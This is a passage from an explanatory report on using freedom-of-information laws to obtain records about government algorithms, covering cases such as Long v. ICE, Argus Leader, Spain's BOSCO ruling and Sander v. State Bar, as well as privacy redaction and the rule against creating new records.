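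The judge, Amit Mehta, accepted that a cyberattack was the kind of harm the exemption covers, but twice found the evidence too uncertain to decide whether releasing the records would make one more likely. He then held a two-day hearing in May 2018. Tadgh Smith, an ICE official, testified that a hacker who knew the database's structure could build a copy and practise on it. Smith said this would make the real attack more precise and might let the hacker hide the traces.

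TRAC's expert, Paul Clark, said the information would save an attacker only "a couple queries". But Clark had not known how sensitive some of the data were. Smith had described them to the judge in a closed session, where TRAC could not challenge his evidence.

In *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that ICE could withhold diagrams showing how its database tables were connected, but had to check whether it could safely release other material, such as table names, field names and codes. Judge Mehta reasoned that the schema was like a museum map in the hands of art thieves, which wouldn't get them through the door but would help them move faster once inside. In response to the argument that every detail added some risk, he said that a policy of withholding everything was incompatible with FOIA.

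ICE then proposed a review that would have taken more than 66 years, according to *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (2014)*, a case history by the consumer-rights group Public Citizen. In 2021 the court ordered ICE to produce its data dictionaries and code tables with limited redactions. ICE released them over the following year, but TRAC argued that it had blacked out too much.

Mehta largely agreed in December 2025. Most of the disagreement concerned primary and foreign keys, the fields that link tables. For example, the main database has an Attorney table, which gives each lawyer a code, and a Case table, which uses that code to show who is acting in each case. The field containing the code has the technical name CSE_Aty_ID and the plain-English name "Attorney ID". TRAC had accepted that ICE could withhold the technical names of linking fields. The judge also let ICE withhold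 their definitions and data types, but ordered it to release their plain-English names.

ICE had not explained how a name like "Attorney ID" would help a hacker. Smith testified in 2018 that the agency gave out plain-English names to reduce that risk. In March 2023, in response to a separate request, ICE also sent TRAC a spreadsheet with headings such as "Detainer ID" and "Subject ID" that the agency appeared to be withholding in the lawsuit. By comparing releases like these, TRAC could work out what was probably under some of the redactions. One redaction seemed to cover "INS", the initials of an immigration agency that no longer exists.

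In *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also ordered ICE to release everything it had redacted from table names and descriptions, along with the names of fields whose codes are explained in lookup tables. ICE could still withhold details of current operations and of its links to other active law-enforcement databases. The order came fifteen years after the first request. Burnham had died by then, according to Setty's *DC Judge Orders ICE To Disclose Metadata In FOIA Fight* (2025).

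The security evidence in the two cases was similar, and in both the requester's expert conceded that a schema would be of some use to an attacker. The trial judge in the Chicago case required clear and convincing evidence that release would endanger the system, while federal law required only that release could reasonably be expected to create a risk. Although the federal test was easier for an agency to meet, TRAC obtained more than Chapman because Mehta considered each kind of information separately. The Illinois Supreme Court treated everything Chapman had requested as a file layout, so it had no separate kinds of information to consider.

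### A weak request and a strong one

Here is a weak request about ClaimCheck:

> Please send me all information about the algorithms and AI that the city uses to detect benefit fraud, including any data showing bias.

Staff who think of ClaimCheck as a case-management tool may decide that the request doesn't cover it. "All information" could include years of emails, which gives the city grounds to call the request too broad or too expensive. Officials would have to judge what counts as "data showing bias", and if nobody has tested the system, they can truthfully say they have none. The request also doesn't specify any dates.

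A stronger request uses the name from a register or contract and the columns from the schema:

| Wording | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| "I request data from ClaimCheck, or from any other software that the benefits office uses to score or select claims for investigation." | It names the system and describes its function, so it still works if staff use another name. |
| "For every score from 1 January to 31 December 2025, whether or not the city referred the case, please provide score_date, model_version, score and referred from the RISK_SCORE table." | It sets a period and tells a database administrator which columns to extract. It includes people the system didn't flag, whom the requester needs for comparison. |
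| "For each score, please add gender and birth_year from CLAIMANT, and outcome_cd from INVESTIGATION if there was an investigation." | It allows comparisons between groups without asking for names or full dates of birth. |
| "Please replace claimant_id with a random number that stays the same for each person." | It keeps one person's scores together without revealing who the person is. |
| "Please include the meaning of each code and a plain-English name for each column." | It makes the data readable, and an agency may release plain names even if it withholds technical ones. |
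| "If you withhold any column, please cite the exemption and release the others." | It asks the agency to consider each column separately. |
| "Please send the data as a spreadsheet or CSV file, and tell me about any fee before you start." | It asks for a format that software can read and avoids an unexpected bill. |

A requester who doesn't know the column names can first ask for the data dictionary. TRAC's request is a useful model because it listed the tables and fields, the codes, and the links between tables as separate items, so an agency that refuses to say how its tables are connected may still release the rest. If the agency refuses to release any of the dictionary, as Illinois agencies now can, the requester can describe the columns in ordinary words: the date of each score, the score itself, whether the case went to an investigator, and what the investigator found.

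## Refusals based on trade secrets, security and crime prevention

An agency can refuse even a request that names the right tables and columns. Suppose someone asks the city that runs ClaimCheck for the formula behind its risk scores. The city might refuse on the grounds that the formula belongs to the company that wrote the software, that hackers could exploit the code, or that claimants who knew the formula could avoid a check. Each reason falls under a different exemption and requires different evidence. A formula that is useless to a hacker may still help someone hide a fraud, and neither risk depends on how much the company spent developing the formula.

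### Trade secrets after *Argus Leader*

Exemption 4 of the US federal FOIA covers trade secrets. It also covers privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a "person", a term that includes companies but not federal agencies. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), a federal appeals court defined a trade secret narrowly, as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make or prepare goods and results from innovation or substantial effort. A vendor's source code might fit that definition. Its manuals, prices and test results usually have to qualify as confidential commercial information instead, so whether an agency can withhold them depends largely on what "confidential" means.

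For 45 years the leading case was *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974). Under that decision, an agency could withhold information the government had required a company to supply if the agency showed that release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm, or would make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food stamps every year. The department released the shops' names and addresses but withheld the totals. A trial judge found that publishing the totals might do shops some harm, but not substantial competitive harm, and ordered the department to release them. The department did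 not appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, took over the case.

The association won by six votes to three. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning, which does not require substantial harm. Information now qualifies as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Breyer and two colleagues agreed that the old test was too strict, but would still have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests.

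The change affects anyone asking a federal agency how a vendor tested its software. Under the old test, an agency that withheld a validation study might have had to explain how a rival could profit from it. Now the agency can point to the vendor's habit of keeping such studies private and to a confidentiality clause in the contract, both of which the vendor largely controls.

Agencies still have some duty to show harm. Since 2016, FOIA has allowed them to withhold information only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) that, for Exemption 4, the harm must be to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. The court found that the drug company in that case had shown enough foreseeable harm, so the requirement may not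 be hard to meet.

Disclosure can hurt vendors, because software is easy to copy and a document an agency releases to one requester is effectively available to competitors too. If agencies can't promise secrecy, some firms may refuse to sell to them or may give them less documentation, which would leave officials knowing even less about the systems they run.

The trade-secret argument is much weaker for records of what a system did. A rival couldn't rebuild ClaimCheck from the number of women and men it flagged. The city produced those figures by running the software, so under a law worded like Exemption 4 it could not easily claim to have obtained them from the vendor. Releasing individual scores carries more risk, because someone with thousands of scores, and all the information that went into each one, might work out a simple formula. The city could address that risk by withholding some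 of the inputs while releasing the scores and outcomes.

*Argus Leader* interpreted the federal law, but states have their own public-records laws. In New York, the exemption under the Freedom of Information Law still depends on whether releasing a company's information would cause substantial injury to its competitive position. In the UK, an authority that relies on the exemption for trade secrets and commercial interests must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. A requester outside the federal system can therefore ask for evidence of harm that a federal agency might no longer have to provide.

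### When only the vendor has the code

New York City's education department rated teachers with a value-added model, which predicts pupils' test scores and attributes any difference between the predicted and actual scores to the teacher. The department released the ratings, with teachers' names, to news organisations under public-records law. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, used the same law to request the model's source code, and the department refused. In a 2017 TED talk, she said she later found out that nobody in New York City had access to the formula. A research centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had developed the model.

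An agency can refuse a request for records it doesn't have without citing an exemption. But a public-records law may also apply to records held outside the agency. New York's law covers information that someone keeps or produces "with or for an agency". In *Encore College Bookstores v. Auxiliary Service Corporation* (1995), the state's highest court ruled that this included a list of course textbooks that a private contractor held for a public college. The rival bookshop that requested the list still didn't get it, because the court found that releasing it would cause substantial competitive injury.

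A requester could use *Encore* to argue that a vendor keeps an agency's scores "for" the agency. This argument is harder to make for source code that the vendor owns and licenses to many customers. UK law raises a similar question because it covers information that another person holds on an authority's behalf. Neither rule would clearly have helped the people who asked English councils for Xantura's list of predictive characteristics, since Xantura kept that list for its own business.

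The US federal rule is narrower. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), researchers on a federally funded diabetes study had kept their raw data. The government had a right to obtain the data but had never done so, and the Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records. If a contract merely allows an agency to inspect a vendor's code, the public may have nothing to request unless the agency takes a copy.

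An agency can prevent much of this trouble by putting disclosure terms in the contract before it buys. The contract can require the vendor to deliver the variable list, data dictionary and validation results by a set date, and to let the agency export every score along with the model version that produced it. It can also limit confidentiality to passages that the vendor marks and justifies. A better contract would also let the agency publish the validation results, because an agency that has them can still call them proprietary. Some agencies told EPIC that Pondera's validation tests were proprietary.

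Such wording can affect whether the exemption applies. After *Argus Leader*, the US Department of Justice advised agencies to check whether the government had indicated, when a company submitted information, that it would make the information public. If it had, and had given no assurance of confidentiality, the information would generally fall outside Exemption 4. A vendor that wins a contract on those terms can't easily claim later that it expected confidentiality.

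Amsterdam's standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems let auditors see more than the public can. Suppliers must explain how a system works and which choices they made in building it. They must also give the city access to technical details, which can include source code, when it needs to check the system. This keeps the technical details from a vendor's competitors, but residents have to rely on the city to inspect them.

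Idaho, which had sent the Maryland students only a partial description of its risk assessments, passed a stronger rule in 2019. Its law on pretrial risk assessment tools lets the public inspect the documents and data used to build and validate a tool. Builders cannot use trade-secret claims to block discovery of that material in court. Under a statute like this, each agency doesn't have to negotiate disclosure separately, though a vendor that dislikes the law can decline to sell in the state.

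### Could people game a system they understood?

Agencies may refuse a request on crime-prevention grounds because people who read the record could change their behaviour. Exemption 7(E) of the federal FOIA protects records that an agency compiled for law enforcement if release would reveal techniques, procedures or guidelines for investigations or prosecutions. For guidelines, the agency must also show that release could reasonably be expected to risk helping people get round the law. Courts disagree about whether it must show this for techniques and procedures too. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. requires it for all three, but sets a low bar. The federal appeals court in New York requires it only for guidelines, so an agency there can withhold a secret technique without proving any risk.

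The UK's law-enforcement exemption, section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, applies only if disclosure would be at least likely to prejudice an activity such as preventing crime, collecting tax or operating immigration controls. "Likely" means a real and significant risk, which can be below 50%. Even then, the authority must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

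Agencies have a sensible argument for keeping their selection rules secret. A fraud team can check only a small share of claims, and anyone who knows how it chooses them can more easily avoid a check. If ClaimCheck flags every claimant who receives a transfer of more than €500, a person hiding income can arrange for transfers of €490. The rule would become less useful for finding fraud, and honest claimants who had never read it would make up a larger share of the people flagged.

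In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argued that the threat of gaming depends on what the system measures, and that it justifies less secrecy than agencies and companies often claim. People can game a system only if they can change what it measures, and the change does damage only if it makes the score less accurate. The first three rows of the table below use the kinds of information in Rotterdam's model, and the last two are invented.

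| What the system uses | Can a claimant change it? | Likely effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Age or a history of illness | No | Claimants learn what raises their score but can't lower it |
| Years at the same address | Only slowly or at great cost | Very few people would rearrange their lives around it |
| Having a plan for finding work | Yes | Some people make a real plan, which the agency wants, and others pretend to |
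| An answer on a form that nobody checks | Easily | Dishonest claimants give whichever answer is safest |
| A payment limit that triggers a check | Easily | Dishonest claimants stay just below the limit |

An agency could release the names of the variables in the first two rows at little risk, and these are the variables most likely to reveal discrimination. It has better grounds for withholding the exact payment limit, or the unchecked answer that lowers a score. An agency that withholds the whole list ignores the fact that people can change the size of a bank transfer far more easily than their age.

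However, an organised group can sometimes get around criteria based on traits that no individual can alter, because it chooses whom to put forward. For example, the Home Office uses a tool to pick out couples whose marriages it may investigate as shams, and one of the tool's criteria is the age difference between the partners. A couple can't change their ages, but someone arranging sham marriages for money could match people of similar ages. Likewise, a fraudster with a stock of stolen identities could submit claims under the ones that score lowest. The agency's case for secrecy is therefore stronger for these crimes than the table suggests.

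The Public Law Project asked for all eight criteria that the Home Office's tool uses to flag possible sham marriages. The Home Office withheld most of them, saying that people could use them to evade immigration controls. The charity challenged the refusal under information law, but the withheld criteria stayed secret. The Home Office also released an equality assessment, which showed that the tool flagged couples that included Greek, Albanian, Bulgarian or Romanian nationals at higher rates than most others. Those rates gave the Public Law Project grounds to allege discrimination, and nobody could use them to disguise a sham marriage. But the charity could not establish what caused the difference without the criteria.

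A British tribunal was less willing to accept a predicted harm in *Elsbury v. Information Commissioner* (2025). Thomas Elsbury, a tax adviser, had asked whether HMRC used AI in checking claims for research and development tax relief. HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it. It later refused to confirm or deny holding any, saying that an answer could help people make false claims. The Information Commissioner accepted this, but the tribunal found the risk speculative and ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information. A yes or no would give a fraudster almost no help, so the ruling doesn't settle whether HMRC could withhold details of how a tool works.

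Agencies can also design checks that still work after their details are disclosed. Because the DWP's Advances Model includes a random sample of low-scoring cases, someone who learned how to get a low score would still face some chance of a check. A larger sample would raise that chance but use more staff time on claims that are probably honest.

### The Brennan Center and New York's police

The New York Police Department used both the crime-prevention and trade-secret arguments against the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. In June 2016 the center asked the department for records about its testing, development and use of predictive policing software, which estimates where crimes are likely to happen. The department refused, and the center sued that December.

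New York's law lets agencies withhold records that would reveal criminal investigative techniques, unless the techniques are routine. The leading case is *Fink v. Lefkowitz* (1979), about a manual for investigating fraud in nursing homes. The state's highest court considered whether people who read the manual could anticipate investigators' inquiries and adjust their conduct to evade detection. It allowed the state to withhold the parts that would help a dishonest owner do this.

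In December 2017 Justice Shlomo Hagler, a state trial judge, ordered the police to release more of the records the Brennan Center had requested. The documents showed that the department had tried products from Azavea, KeyStats and PredPol before building its own system. Criminals can't use a list of companies or the results of an old software trial to plan a burglary, but those records help the public see whether the police had any evidence that the software worked before they adopted it.

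Police have a stronger case for withholding current crime predictions, because a burglar who sees them can choose another street far more easily than a benefit claimant can change age. Those predictions become less useful to burglars as the police make new ones. An auditor can use last year's predictions just as well to check whether the software kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, so delaying release could satisfy both the police and the auditor.

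### Spain's BOSCO case

An agency that cites computer security worries that an attacker could break into the system, which could happen even if the scoring rules gave nothing away. In *Chapman v. Chicago* and *Long v. ICE*, the government made this argument about descriptions of databases. The concern is more serious for source code because, as Chapman's own expert pointed out, that is where attackers find the flaws they exploit. A Spanish dispute over source code reached the country's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo.

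The program, BOSCO, checks who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) describes how it works. An applicant goes to an electricity company, which enters the household's details on the ministry's website. BOSCO compares them with the legal requirements and returns a green or a red flag. The company has to follow the result and pass it on to the applicant. BOSCO gives reasons only when it cannot complete the check.

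On 17 September 2018 Civio, a Spanish nonprofit that investigates public institutions, requested BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code from the Ministry for the Ecological Transition, along with anything else the developers had delivered that would show how it worked. The ministry didn't answer, so Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance.

The ministry then argued that release would endanger national and public security, expose personal data and allow others to copy a program the state had developed. It also claimed that code was not public information, because a program is neither "content" nor a "document". Colorado had given the Maryland students much the same answer.

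In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the source code. It dismissed the security claims because the ministry had barely argued them, but accepted that intellectual property protected the code. Civio received a functional analysis, which described what the program was meant to do, and a set of test cases, which listed applicants' possible situations and how BOSCO should respond to each.

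That year Civio reported that BOSCO was turning away people who were entitled to the discount. It told the courts that the program refused the discount to widows who qualified and asked large families for a consent that the regulations didn't require. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) puts the number of people receiving the discount at about 1.1 million, out of 5.5 million who could potentially have had it. Civio blamed the complicated application process and the lack of reasons for rejections as well as the software, so the gap of 4.4 million isn't a count of the people BOSCO wrongly refused.

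Civio went to court to get the code and lost twice. In December 2021 a judge in Madrid held that the two released documents already showed how the program worked, and rejected the claim that it contained errors. The judge reasoned that applicants who disagreed with a result could challenge it, and that the challenge would be decided on the law, regardless of what the program had done. That reasoning holds only if applicants can tell when a result is wrong, which is difficult when the program returns only a red flag.

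The judge also relied on two expert reports about security. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre advised that revealing source code worsens the weaknesses of any application. The official in charge of the technology warned about "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that nobody responsible for the software has discovered yet. An attacker who studied the code might find one and use it before anyone could write a fix. BOSCO was connected to tax and social security records, and its own data included people's incomes, disabilities and status as victims of gender violence.

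A national appeals court, the Audiencia Nacional, agreed in April 2024 and ordered Civio to pay costs. The judges found the official's report conclusive. It listed what an intruder might do, from altering benefit records to mining cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the official also claimed in the report that someone who knew the code could reach the tax agency's data. However, neither expert report seems to have identified an actual flaw in BOSCO.

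### How the Tribunal Supremo weighed the risks

The Tribunal Supremo heard the case in July 2025 and reversed both decisions in a judgment dated 11 September, almost seven years after the request. By then the transparency council had changed its position on algorithms and no longer defended its original refusal, so the state's lawyers were Civio's only opponents.

Civio had argued that BOSCO's code could not be intellectual property because it acted as a regulation. Spanish law gives no copyright in regulations, and in practice the code determined who received the discount. The judges rejected this argument and treated BOSCO as a tool for applying regulations, and therefore as an ordinary computer program protected by copyright. Civio accepted at the hearing that copyright applied. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) takes a position closer to Civio's original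 view, arguing that public algorithms should meet the same transparency standards as regulations because they settle decisions in advance.

Civio won because Spanish law requires more than a protected interest to refuse a request. Under Article 14.2 of the transparency law, an agency must show that a refusal is justified and proportionate in the particular case, and must consider whether a greater interest supports access. The Tribunal Supremo found that the state had shown only a general risk of unauthorized use of the code. It weighed that risk against the interest in examining a program that decided on its own whether poor households got help, gave them no reasons, and could repeat one mistake across thousands of applications without any independent authority checking it.

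The judges also took into account who owned the code. Copyright lets authors recover the cost of creating a work and rewards them for creating it. The judges considered that purpose much weaker for software that the state had written to carry out a public duty and was not selling. They added that the ministry could reduce any remaining risk through conditions, such as a signed promise to use the code only for a limited purpose or a duty to keep it confidential.

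The judges could not reopen the lower courts' factual finding that disclosure would create some security vulnerability, but they objected to what those courts had concluded from it. The Cryptologic Centre's warning applied to "any" application, so if it were enough to justify a refusal, nobody could ever obtain the source code of a public program. The lower courts had never weighed this general risk against the reasons for disclosure.

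The Tribunal Supremo then weighed the competing interests itself. Civio was asking for the program's code, which contained no applicant's data. Disclosure might help an attacker, but it might also lead officials to build the software more carefully and allow outsiders to report flaws. Spain had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. The judges considered that the ministry had not described the security risk in enough detail, and that the risk was in any case limited to one narrow system.

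The comparison with Radar COVID is limited because an agency that plans to publish its code can write and test it with that in mind, whereas BOSCO's developers may have relied partly on secrecy. The judges required the state to show a specific danger serious enough to outweigh the public interest, and two general reports did not do so. The judges did not, however, claim that disclosure would be safe.

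They also rejected the functional analysis as a sufficient substitute. A specification describes what a program should do, but the code may do something else. Suppose the rules grant the discount to households with incomes of €12,000 or less, and the specification states this correctly. If a programmer writes "less than €12,000", the program will deny the discount to a household with exactly €12,000. Test cases would reveal the mistake only if one of them used that figure.

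### What has happened to the code since

The judgment obliges the state to give Civio the code, but Civio reported that it still did not have it at the end of 2025 and made enforcing the ruling one of its goals for 2026. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, a page that collects the documents from the lawsuit, includes the functional analysis, the test cases and the judgment, but no source code. A confidentiality condition might explain why the code is missing, though Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, did not mention a handover either when describing Civio's plans that August.

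Spanish public bodies have repeatedly ignored transparency rulings. Civio counted 324 rulings that central government bodies had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level. A requester who wins a ruling in Spain may therefore need a second round of legal action to get the information.

Civio's next requests will test whether the BOSCO ruling changes how other agencies behave. Vink reported in August 2026 that Civio was preparing to ask about algorithms in social security and the public employment services, and would cite the ruling. Civio had a €25,000 grant for the work from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports legal cases about digital rights. It plans to record the arguments agencies use to resist and take two or three of the refusals to court.

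Those agencies may try to distinguish their systems from BOSCO, which applies fixed legal rules that a programmer can read in its code. Juan Pedro Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the ruling, later wrote in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública* that machine learning is different, and that in deep learning it is hard to understand how each piece of data affects a prediction. A right to the source code of such a system could leave a requester in the same position as the reporters in Rotterdam before they obtained the model file.

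An agency might also argue that outside supervision now exists. The lack of an independent authority was one reason for ordering disclosure, and Quintana Carretero describes a new European authority whose tasks include checking whether an algorithm follows the law it is supposed to apply. The strength of this argument would depend on whether anyone inspects the particular system.

### If a vendor owns the code

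The state owned BOSCO, which removed the hardest trade-secret problem. Spanish and US federal law lead to different results depending on who owns the code and who has a copy.

| Situation | US federal FOIA | Spain's transparency law |
|---|---|---|
| The agency wrote the code | Exemption 4 doesn't cover it, because the agency did not obtain it from an outside person. Exemption 7(E) still might. | The agency must weigh any harm against the public interest, as in BOSCO. |
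| A vendor owns the code and the agency has a copy | The agency can generally withhold it if the vendor keeps it private and release would harm the vendor's commercial interests. | The agency must still weigh the interests, but the vendor can point to real commercial losses. |
| Only the vendor has the code | It is usually not an agency record. | The agency may be able to demand it, if the contract provides for that. |

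The US trade-secret exemption never applies to a program the government wrote itself, so US law can look more generous on this point. A requester would still have to persuade a court that software is a "record", and federal courts have ruled both ways.

A US requester is in a much weaker position when a vendor owns the program. Exemption 4 has no public-interest test, so the software's effect on who can afford electricity doesn't count in favor of disclosure. A federal agency can't choose to release the code anyway, because the Trade Secrets Act generally makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

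Spain's requirement to weigh interests also covers vendors' code, since the law applies to information that public bodies acquire as well as information they produce. Civio reads the judgment as applying to any program that public bodies use and that affects citizens. This fits the judges' view that the need for transparency comes from what a program decides, whoever wrote it. But their answer on intellectual property relied heavily on state ownership of the program, and a company that sells the same product to other governments could show a loss that the ministry could not. The law also gives affected companies fifteen days to object before an agency decides. A requester could still win access to a vendor's code, but the BOSCO judgment doesn't guarantee it.

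The confidentiality conditions the judges suggested may be especially useful in vendor cases. A Spanish agency could let an organisation inspect a company's code under a signed agreement without revealing it to the company's rivals. US FOIA does not allow such an agreement, because a record available to one requester is available to everyone. However, an inspector bound to secrecy might find an error and be unable to publish the lines of code that prove it.

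None of this helps if the vendor never gave the agency a copy. Article 4 of Spain's transparency law requires government contractors to supply information that an agency needs to answer requests, but only on the terms in their contracts. If a Spanish ministry buys a scoring system under a contract that doesn't require the vendor to supply this information, someone in O'Neil's position could be refused there too.

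## Privacy redactions, file formats and the rule against creating new records

Civio could ask for BOSCO's code without requesting data about the households the program turned away. But an audit of how a system treats different groups usually needs data with one row per person, including the score, the decision and details such as race, health or immigration status.

Privacy is the hardest exemption for a requester to dismiss, because it protects the same people the audit should help. A vendor that loses a trade secret loses money, and an agency can fix a security flaw or change a payment limit after disclosure, but nobody can take back a spreadsheet that reveals who has depression or lacks a residence permit. Requesters don't have to give a reason, so an employer or an abusive former partner can get the same file that an agency releases to a careful researcher.

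The US federal FOIA has two privacy exemptions. Exemption 6 covers personnel, medical and similar files if release would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". Exemption 7(C) covers law-enforcement records and is easier for an agency to justify using, because release need only be reasonably likely to cause an unwarranted invasion. Under both, courts weigh a person's privacy against what the record would show about the government's conduct. When the record is a spreadsheet, the agency often blacks out some columns and releases the rest.

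### Identifying people without their names

Suppose the city that runs ClaimCheck, the invented fraud-scoring system, deletes names and claimant numbers and releases these rows:

| Row | Gender | Birth year | District | Health condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female | 1958 | Harbour | Depression | 0.71 |
| 2 | Male | 1984 | Harbour | Addiction | 0.52 |
| 3 | Male | 1984 | Harbour | Addiction | 0.44 |
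| 4 | Female | 1990 | Mill | None | 0.18 |
| 5 | Female | 1990 | Mill | Asthma | 0.23 |

Someone who knows that a claimant is a woman born in 1958 and living in Harbour will find only row 1 and learn about her depression and her score. The two Harbour men have identical entries in the first three columns, so a neighbour can't tell which row is whose. But both rows record an addiction, so the neighbour learns that both men have one. The women in Mill have more protection, since a neighbour learns only that one of the two has asthma.

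Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor who specialises in data privacy, described two re-identification risks in evidence set out in the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Sander v. State Bar of California* (2018). A unique re-identification matches one row of data to one person. A group re-identification matches a few rows to a few people, which Sweeney considered similarly harmful. She gave the example of a release showing that six of seven named people had a genetic disposition toward cancer.

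Sweeney also invented a widely used safeguard, k-anonymity. Data are k-anonymous if every row is identical to at least k − 1 others in the chosen columns. The ClaimCheck table fails on gender, birth year and district even when k is 2, because row 1 matches no other row. Rows 2 and 3 pass but still reveal the men's addictions, so k-anonymity in those columns doesn't guarantee privacy.

People can still be identifiable in a larger file. A city with 50,000 claimants may have only one woman of a particular age and nationality in a particular postcode. The groups an auditor most wants to check are often small minorities, whose members are the easiest to identify.

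### When does a database query create a record?

Under the rule against creating new records, which the Supreme Court applied to FOIA in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980), officials don't have to do research for anyone who asks. The rule is harder to apply to databases than to paper files because staff rarely look at the stored tables directly. They run a query, which the Center for Investigative Reporting (2021) and two other media groups described in a court brief as an instruction to select part of the data and return it in a requested arrangement. If every new arrangement counted as a new record, agencies could refuse most requests for data.

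Congress partly addressed this problem in 1996 by defining a FOIA search to include looking through records "by automated means". A House committee wrote in its report that officials might need some programming to retrieve data, and that this would not amount to creating records.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) still made the new-record argument two decades later, in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. USDOJ*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the case in 2021. In March 2017 the center, a nonprofit newsroom, had asked how many guns ATF traced back to former police ownership each year from 2006. ATF's database held more than 6.8 million traces in over 75 tables. Each completed trace had a "close-out code", and four of the codes showed that a gun had come from a police force or another government agency. ATF conceded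 that it could search for those codes but argued that the center wanted a statistic, which would not exist until someone produced it.

The appeals court disagreed, holding that a query's output is an existing record as long as the information and the data fields are already in the database, even if nobody at the agency has seen it in that form. The judges compared running a query to searching a filing cabinet, and the results to a stack of redacted papers.

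The appeals judges sent the case back to the trial court because they could not tell whether a reasonable search of ATF's database would return the answer or whether staff would have to do more analysis. ATF might have produced a list of matching traces for the reporters to count, or just the number of matches. Congress had restricted ATF's spending on releasing trace data but allowed it to publish aggregate statistics, so releasing only the number was easier. One judge dissented because he thought the spending restriction blocked the request altogether. The Center for Investigative Reporting (2023) later reported that it had received the data and a settlement payment.

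Under this reasoning, a federal agency with a system like ClaimCheck could not refuse to count flagged women just because nobody had counted them before. Courts have been less willing to order agencies to change the values in a record. In 2007 the Center for Public Integrity, another newsroom, offered to let the Federal Communications Commission replace companies' exact figures with ranges. A federal trial court refused to order this because the commission would have had to choose the new numbers.

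That distinction causes trouble for anyone requesting data about people. Replacing exact values with broader ones is a common way to protect privacy. An agency can therefore argue that its rows are too private to release unchanged, and that replacing the values would create a new record.

### Sander v. State Bar of California

Law professor Richard Sander faced both arguments when he and the First Amendment Coalition sought records on everyone who took the California bar exam from 1972 to 2008, including race, law school, grades, admission-test scores and exam results. They hoped the data would help researchers study whether preferential admissions contributed to racial gaps in pass rates.

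In *Sander v. State Bar of Cal* (2013), the California Supreme Court found enough public interest to require disclosure if the State Bar could protect applicants' privacy and no other interest outweighed the public's. It left open whether the changes needed to protect privacy would create new records. More than a dozen past applicants and two associations of Black lawyers then joined the case on the State Bar's side, fearing that release would expose private information and damage reputations. Requests for data about racial disparities can therefore face opposition from members of the groups they concern.

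Sander's experts proposed four ways to protect applicants' privacy. Two of these methods required at least 11 applicants to share each combination of law school, graduation year, race and whether the person had ever passed. The experts did not apply this test to grades or admission-test scores, which they did not regard as publicly available. Sweeney replied that an outsider might know or find those grades and scores, and testified that the proposed data revealed information about specific people.

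Sweeney's undergraduates had already identified people in similar data on minority law students, according to the Equal Justice Society's *Court of Appeal Upholds State Bar's Decision to Protect Bar Applicant Privacy* (2018). Sander had received those data from several University of California law schools and posted them online. The California Bar Journal reported that Luk Arbuckle, an expert for Sander's side, considered the proposed protection reasonable but admitted that no method could eliminate the risk.

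The trial judge rejected the request on five grounds, including a 2015 state law that made bar admission records confidential. In August 2018 the Court of Appeal upheld the decision solely on the ground that the request would require creating new records. The proposals would have reduced eight racial categories to four, grouped law schools into classes and replaced some test scores with medians. The court accepted that a California agency may have to extract, compile or redact data, but held that it need not replace existing data with new data.

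The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned that the ruling could keep the public from getting records from any database that contains private information, even when requesters ask the agency to anonymise that information. Thirteen media organisations joined a press-freedom group in urging the state's supreme court to review the ruling, according to the Reporters Committee's *Sander v. State Bar of California* (2018).

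The ruling left open whether a court could order the release of only some of the columns. Sander's side never asked the trial court for this, so the appeal judges refused to consider it. Deleting a column is ordinary redaction, so a requester in California can ask for all the columns and also list a smaller set that the agency could release without changing any values.

### ACLU v. ICE

ICE's data raised the narrower question of whether an agency must replace an identifying number with a meaningless one. ICE files its electronic records by event, so a person's arrest is in one dataset and the detention that follows is in another. Only the A-Number, which the government assigns to each immigrant, connects them. An ICE official can enter someone's A-Number and see every event involving that person.

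On 3 October 2018 the Immigrants' Rights Project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked ICE for spreadsheets covering five stages of the deportation process: arrests, risk classification assessments, detentions, removals and bonds. The assessments rate how likely a person is to flee and how dangerous they may be. The ACLU accepted that ICE would delete the A-Numbers, but asked it to replace each one with a unique identifier, a meaningless code that would stay the same for that person in all five datasets.

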